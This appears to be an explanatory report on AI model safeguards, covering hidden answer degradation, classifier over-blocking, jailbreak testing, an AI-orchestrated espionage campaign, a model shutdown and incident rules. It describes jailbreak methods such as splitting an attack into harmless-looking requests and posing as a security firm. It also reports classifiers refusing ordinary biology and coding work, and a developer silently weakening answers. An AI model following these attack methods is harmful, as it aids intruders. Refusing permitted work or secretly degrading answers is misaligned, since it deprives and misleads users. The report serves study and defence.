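The original system card for Fable 5 made an exception to visible fallback. If someone asked for help developing a frontier language model, Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less effective without telling the user. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes the methods Anthropic listed, which included changing the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

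Anthropic said it restricted this work because it didn't want to speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but an unenforced ban would stop only those who chose to follow it. Hiding the restriction made it harder to get around, since a competitor who sees a block knows to reword the request. Leodex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* reported that visible safeguards would produce more false positives, presumably because a classifier that people can test has to block a wider range of requests.

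Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, objected that a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me is categorically misaligned". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes him and also reports a worry that the measure would hinder benchmarking and public-interest research. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, critics also suspected that Anthropic wanted to avoid helping its competitors. Both motives would lead to the same restriction, so the restriction doesn't show which mattered more.

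Secrecy also hides mistakes, because a researcher whom the classifier wrongly flagged wouldn't know to complain. The US agencies' later advice to degrade answers for suspected distillers has the same drawback.

Anthropic backed down on 10 June, the day after the launch. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's apology to Wired for making "the wrong tradeoff". From then on, flagged requests of this kind fell back to Opus with a notice. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction. Lambert, in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, praised the quick change but said it did not fully restore trust.

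### How often the classifiers interrupted people

Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. This doesn't mean that the false-positive rate was just under 5%, because some of the flagged sessions were real misuse. The figure also looks a hundred times worse than the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues reported for Anthropic's earlier classifier system, but the two count different things:

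| Figure | What it counts | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Sessions with at least one flag | Fable 5's new classifiers |
| 0.05% | Individual queries flagged in live Claude traffic | The earlier system, built to stop help with weapons |
| About 0.03% | Traffic Anthropic expected to affect | The hidden limits on AI development |

A session can include many requests. If each request had an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, about 1% of 20-request sessions and about 5% of 100-request sessions would include at least one flag. Fable's classifiers also covered far more subjects, with a wider margin. The figures are therefore compatible, but converting one into the other requires knowing how long the sessions were and how the flags clustered.

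An average also gives little information about any particular group of users. If 4% of sessions concerned biology or security, and all of those and no others fell back, Anthropic could truthfully say that 96% of sessions had no fallback, even though biologists never got an answer from Fable. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the benchmarking company Vals AI reported a result close to this, with refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

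Understanding AI cited "What is protein?" as a question that showed how strict the filters were. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reported that blocks could come on a user's first message. The headline is wrong, because Anthropic's figure of under 5% covers flags of every kind, not only blocks of "Hello". Something in the user's memory or files, rather than the greeting, may have caused some of these blocks.

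Programmers also complained. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. The classifier that Anthropic added after the June suspension made the problem worse for a time because, according to Anthropic, it flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

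*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defends the trade-off, although its author couldn't get Fable to discuss its own system card. It argues that without these safeguards the public would have had Opus all the time, so getting Opus in 5% of sessions was still an improvement. The argument is good when applied to the apps, where a flagged user gets roughly the answer Opus would have given anyway. It is weaker for a developer whose software received a refusal, or for someone whose project changed models halfway through.

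### Testing a mixture of two models

Independent testers had to decide whether to measure Fable alone or the combination of Fable and Opus that customers actually used. Vals AI published scores for both:

| Test | Opus answers the flagged questions | Flagged questions count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index, an overall score | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 93.18% (2nd place) | 55.56% (94th place) |

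The gap of nearly 38 points on the academic science test comes from questions that Fable refused and Opus then answered correctly, so the classifiers must have blocked at least three in eight of the test's questions. The overall index hardly changed and doesn't show the scale of this blocking, much as the 95% figure doesn't show what happened to biologists.

On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable refused about 35% of the tasks. It passed 22.8% of those it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on those the safeguards diverted to Opus. The gap may partly reflect difficulty, because the two groups contained different tasks. Testers using Claude Code had to search a separate log to find out which model had answered. Even a careful score could soon be out of date, because Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time.

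### The biology update in August

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported in August that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic had rewritten the rules in the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail, consulted experts on the changes and retrained the classifier. Users could now ask Fable to interpret lab results or explain symptoms. Questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to an Opus model, by then Opus 5.

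The following month, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the 85% differently, as a fall in flags on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Suppose there had been 1,000 biology fallbacks, 800 on elementary or medical questions and 200 on professional research. If the 85% applied only to the first group, 320 fallbacks would remain, a drop of 68%. If it applied to all of them, 150 would remain, so at least 50 of the research questions would no longer trigger a fallback.

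Anthropic said it had checked that the new classifier would still "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research. The announcement didn't include a miss rate from before or after the update, so readers couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from greater accuracy rather than from letting more risky questions through.

### Fewer cybersecurity interventions in Fable 5.1

Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September. The summary in *Made with Fable 5.1* says the model's cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives. The detailed section says Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, a different measure because it includes justified blocks. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the change as fewer interventions.

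Part of the drop came from a rule change. Anthropic began letting everyone use Fable to look for flaws in source code, as in the invented example above. It still blocked searches for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need because they often don't have the source code. It also still blocked penetration testing and writing exploits.

The system card for Fable 5.1 has better evidence that accuracy improved. Anthropic sampled real cybersecurity traffic from older models and used a language model to pick out purely defensive sessions, such as those fixing known flaws. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5. Anthropic had always meant to allow this kind of work, so the new rule on finding flaws can't explain the whole improvement.

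This time, Anthropic also published evidence on misuse that the classifiers miss. Fable 5.1's classifiers did so well on a set of harmful examples that Anthropic called the test fully saturated, which means it can no longer show small differences between classifiers. Fable 5.1 resisted an automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 did. Gray Swan, a security company, ran its own automated attacks and got useful answers to only two of 200 questions, both dual-use.

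Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests attacking Fable 5.1, and never got a complete working exploit from it alone. But in ten sessions, its testers split an attack into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and Fable answered them. Four of those sessions ended in a working exploit after a weaker model supplied the missing parts. Anthropic doesn't treat the answers as failures, because its rules allow each request, and it expects that weaker models could do as well without Fable. If that is right, Fable's answers gave the attackers little extra help. Still, testing whether a classifier follows the rules can't detect harm from requests that the rules allow.

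Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the underlying model had become better at hacking. In one test, Mythos 5.1 built working exploits for the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5. A classifier that has become better at separating harmless requests from harmful ones can have both a wider margin and fewer false positives.

### The position under Fable 5.2

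Fable 5.2 still falls back to other models in the same main areas. Flagged requests about offensive hacking go to Opus 4.8, and those about biology or a narrow set of AI development tasks go to Opus 5. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no fallback. Anthropic tells users on its help page to expect "high fallback rates" in cybersecurity and doesn't recommend Fable for professional biology. The page has no percentage for false positives or missed misuse under 5.2.

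According to the page, false-positive rates as of September were lowest for biology, distillation and AI development. Anthropic now charges for the input when it blocks a request in one of these areas before the model produces any output, to make coordinated attacks on its safeguards more expensive. It still doesn't charge for such blocks in cybersecurity.

Charging for blocked prompts may burden honest users more than attackers. At Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million input tokens, a biologist who submits a 100,000-token document pays $1 if a classifier blocks it by mistake, plus the price of the Opus answer. An attacker could send 100,000 prompts of 500 tokens each for $500.

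## Slowing or stopping a service during an incident

Anthropic took about two months to improve Fable 5's biology classifier. A company that discovers an attack in progress needs to respond faster. In *Deployment corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams, then researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describe what such a company could do and how it should prepare.

### Five ways to restrict a model

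They sorted the available measures into five kinds:

| Kind | Examples |
|---|---|
| User restrictions | Block certain people or groups, or keep access only for an approved list |
| Frequency limits | Cap prompts, calls to other software, end users or applications |
| Capability restrictions | Filter outputs, shorten the text a model can take in, turn off retraining by customers |
| Use restrictions | Ban high-stakes uses, cut the model off from tools such as a web browser |
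| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, power off its servers or destroy it |

A company can slow a service for most customers while exempting a few. In one hypothetical scenario, a developer raises its hourly limit on prompts after a long period of safe use. AI agents, which used to reach the limit a few minutes into each hour, become practical, and someone uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The developer restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers such as emergency services. Because an agent may need thousands of steps to complete a task, limiting how often it can prompt the model also limits what the model can accomplish.

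The plan has four stages. During preparation, the company chooses which events will trigger a restriction, decides who can order it, and agrees with customers on what they will use if the model becomes unavailable. During monitoring, staff collect alerts and separate real incidents from false alarms. During execution, they contain the harm and then fix its cause, while informing the authorities and affected customers. During recovery, they test the repair, restore service and find out why nobody caught the problem earlier. Preparation matters most for the approved list, because there isn't time to vet thousands of customers during an incident.

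O'Brien and colleagues would let software act alone when harm could happen too quickly for a person to step in. They cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. They would keep people in charge of unanticipated problems. They also expect companies to hesitate to slow or stop a service, since customers whose products break may move to a less careful competitor.

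None of this works once a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) are public or stolen, because the developer has no control over other people's copies. Cloud companies retain some control because most large-scale use runs on their machines and they can cut off a customer, but they can't stop someone who runs a smaller model at home.

### When slowing an account helps

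If people have to notice the misuse and decide what to do about it, the amount an attacker gets is

use before containment = request rate × delay

An attacker who sends two requests a second for ten days sends about 1.7 million. A cap of 50 requests a minute would reduce that to 720,000. Stopping the attacker after one day, even without a cap, would reduce it to about 173,000.

When software bans an account after a fixed number of flags, slowing the attacker's requests doesn't change the average number sent before the ban. If the ban comes at the fifth flag and the classifier flags one harmful request in ten, the attacker sends about 50 harmful requests on average. That takes 25 seconds at two requests a second and about seven weeks at one a day.

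| Who acts, and when | Requests at 2 a second | Requests at 50 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| People, after ten days | 1,728,000 | 720,000 |
| People, after one day | 172,800 | 72,000 |
| Software that runs once an hour | Up to 7,200 | Up to 3,000 |
| Software, at the fifth flag | About 50 | About 50 |

Throttling therefore helps in proportion to how slow the rest of the response is. The last row also depends on the assumption that each request has an independent one-in-ten chance of being flagged. Even then, about 2% of attackers would still be active after 100 requests. An attacker with a jailbreak that fools the classifier every time would never reach five flags, so the company would again have to wait for people to notice.

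Automatic bans also hit honest heavy users, because some of their requests are flagged by mistake. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a business sending two requests a second would get its fifth false flag in about 42 minutes. A better arrangement is to have software slow the account and people decide whether to ban it. If five flags cut an account to one request a minute, an attacker could send only 14,400 more requests during a ten-day wait for review. An honest business could hardly work under the same limit, so the throttle is tolerable only if the review comes within hours.

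Spreading the requests over three accounts would also get around the cap of 50 a minute, unless the company links them.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method Anthropic has found for alerting people to possible misuse sooner. The method adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses to assess the conversation so far, including whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved and how urgently a person should look at it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

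On Fable 5, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier classifies as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The detection percentages don't account for misuse that both systems miss. A 1% false-positive rate is far too high for automatic bans, but the priority scores can help reviewers decide what to read first. Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not found.

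### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an incident in which both the request rate and the delay mattered. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations' systems, and concluded with high confidence that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group attacked about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

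The attackers built a program that divided each operation into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, that looked legitimate on their own. They told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each attack. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

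At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic's public summary first said "thousands of requests per second", which the company corrected the next day. The difference matters for rate limits because several requests a second is much faster than a person can work, but well within what ordinary business customers send. Anthropic's lowest standard tier now allows 4,000 a minute, or about 67 a second. The duration of the activity eventually triggered detection.

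Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The company hasn't published the total number of requests or how long the group had been active before detection, so the 1.7 million in the earlier calculation isn't an estimate for this campaign. If the early bans removed the busiest accounts, most of the use may have stopped well before the ten days ended.

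A quicker response might still have come too late for some targets. Extracting and sorting one victim's database took Claude another two to six hours. With the break-in, the total was three to ten hours, so the data could have been stolen on the first day. If the work ran at a steady two requests a second, a cap of 50 requests a minute would stretch ten hours to 24, giving defenders 14 more hours to respond if someone was already watching.

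O'Brien and colleagues note that security teams sometimes leave an attacker undisturbed to learn who they are and what they want. Banning the first account warns whoever controls the others. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, which gave up some of the chance to learn about the attacker before they were warned, but that seems right when victims are losing data during the wait.

Claude's errors also slowed the attackers. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. After the campaign, Anthropic improved its cybersecurity classifiers and began building prototypes for detecting autonomous attacks earlier. Self-assessment, in which the model judges whether its own conversation is harmful, might have helped, but Claude had already accepted the attackers' cover story.

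### How Fable 5 went offline

The best-documented shutdown began the week Anthropic launched Fable 5, on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy added that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models.

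Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws by prompting it and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read code and fix what was wrong.

A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government gave no warning before it contacted the company on Friday and set a 90-minute deadline. But according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, senior officials had tried for about 24 hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. One official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours".

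At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred the company from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. Under US export rules, giving a foreign national access inside the country counts as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

The order covered only one group of users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its identity checks covered only a small share of customers, and many identity documents don't show citizenship. Anthropic couldn't tell who belonged to the group, so by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone. Its other models stayed available, so most customers had an alternative.

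### The government's reasons and Anthropic's

Officials gave several reasons, which call for different remedies. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos, and said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

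David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the government wanted the jailbreak fixed and that Anthropic had refused (*US Export Controls on Anthropic AI*, 2026). Another official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

Trust between the government and Anthropic was already low. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, reported that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out.

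Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the flaws minor, and that it had seen no sign of a harmful result. It later tested other models, and all eight it named, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company argued that a general rule of withdrawing products over such findings would stop every developer from releasing new models. It supported a government power to block unsafe models, but wanted the process set out in law. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position.

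Anthropic has the better case on the jailbreak itself. If weaker models can do the same thing, withdrawing Fable doesn't limit what attackers can do. Officials had reason to be wary on the day, because much of the reassurance came from a company with a product to sell. But a ban on foreigners is a strange remedy for a jailbreak, since the jailbreak would work just as well for an American criminal.

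The ban fits fears about foreign intelligence services better. But those fears don't depend on Amazon's finding, and a classifier that blocks one technique does little to address them. When Lutnick explained why the controls were ending, he referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models but didn't say what had changed (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

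Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that he confirmed other departments had not formally reviewed the order and said the law didn't require them to review it. Export lawyers have questioned whether the order was legal, since customers use these models remotely and the rules generally don't treat remote use as an export. The government withdrew the order before any court had to decide whether it was legal.

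### The repair and the return

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases and sent those requests to Opus 4.8. That figure comes from retesting a known attack, so it doesn't measure how well Fable would resist a new one.

The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding and debugging, a problem Anthropic reduced in later updates. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak had reached only routine defensive work inside the safety margin. The classifier therefore denied users some useful help in order to block material that attackers could get elsewhere. Its main benefit was probably helping to get the model back online.

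Access returned in stages. On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, an arrangement similar to the approved list that O'Brien, Ee and Williams had recommended preparing in advance. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after nearly 19 days offline. Through 7 July, subscribers on most paid plans could use up to half their weekly limit on Fable. After that date, they had to buy credits to use it. Anthropic didn't present the temporary allowance as a safety measure, and a surge of returning users would have been enough reason to limit usage.

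### Rating a jailbreak

In June, the company and the government had no common way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions:

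| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Experts work much faster, or the model does expert work itself |
| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of use in an attack | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | A trusted person found it and kept it secret | Anyone can find it online |

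The sum sets a minimum level. Assessors can't lower it but can raise it, for example if the developer has no quick fix or if attackers could combine the jailbreak with another one. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy it is to use. Amazon's technique would get CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right.

This first criterion is sensible for a single company deciding which report to deal with first, but it works less well for an industry. If two companies' models have the same dangerous weakness and neither company has fixed it, each could point out that attackers can already get the same help from the other's model, and both jailbreaks would score zero.

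A technique's discoverability score can rise overnight. It is zero while the technique is secret and reaches the maximum as soon as someone posts it. A company that postpones a repair because of a low score is partly betting that the technique will stay secret.

Anthropic presents the scale as an early draft. Its announcement specifies a response only for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that someone is using to cripple power grids or banks. Anthropic would start deploying temporary protections as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports 24 hours a day.

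For everything less severe, the developer still decides how quickly to act. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the leading companies, complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers dispute the severity of what testers report, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee any action. A shared scale could settle some of the arguments about severity, but testers would also need a deadline for the developer to act. A score would not have settled the June dispute either if the government's main worry was foreign intelligence services.

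### Grok's limits by user and place

In January 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, kept its Grok model running but limited who could use one feature and where they could use it. Users of the social network X had been asking Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

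On 9 January, xAI limited image generation through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. Five days later, it announced that the account would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also said it would block users from generating images of real people in underwear or swimwear wherever such images are illegal.

Reuters reported in February that Grok's X account was posting fewer sexualised images. But the Grok chatbot still produced them in 45 of 55 tests that reporters ran in mid-January, and in 29 of 43 at the end of the month. In many of these tests, the reporters had told the chatbot that the person in the photo didn't consent. The tests measured whether the chatbot would comply, not how many people were still asking for such images.

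Requiring payment reduces the number of users and makes each one easier to trace, but it doesn't stop a subscriber from harming someone, and a single image can be enough to do that. Restrictions by place depend on where the user is, so someone in a country that allows these images could still make one of a woman in a country that bans them.

### Deadlines for telling the government

Companies have mostly chosen for themselves when to disclose an incident. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an authority such as the police. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for large developers, with fines of up to $1 million for a first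 violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

The ten days Anthropic spent mapping the attack in September 2025 would have fitted within California's 15-day reporting limit. Under a 72-hour limit, a company in the same position might have to file before it knew how many organisations the attackers had reached. But an early, incomplete report is more useful than a later, complete one to a victim who can change its passwords that day.

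Both deadlines apply only to incidents that the laws define as critical. California's definition covers deaths or injuries that result from a stolen model or from loss of control over a model, harm on a catastrophic scale, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. The law sets the threshold for catastrophic harm at risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A handful of break-ins by spies, Amazon's jailbreak and the images that Grok made would probably all fall below that threshold.
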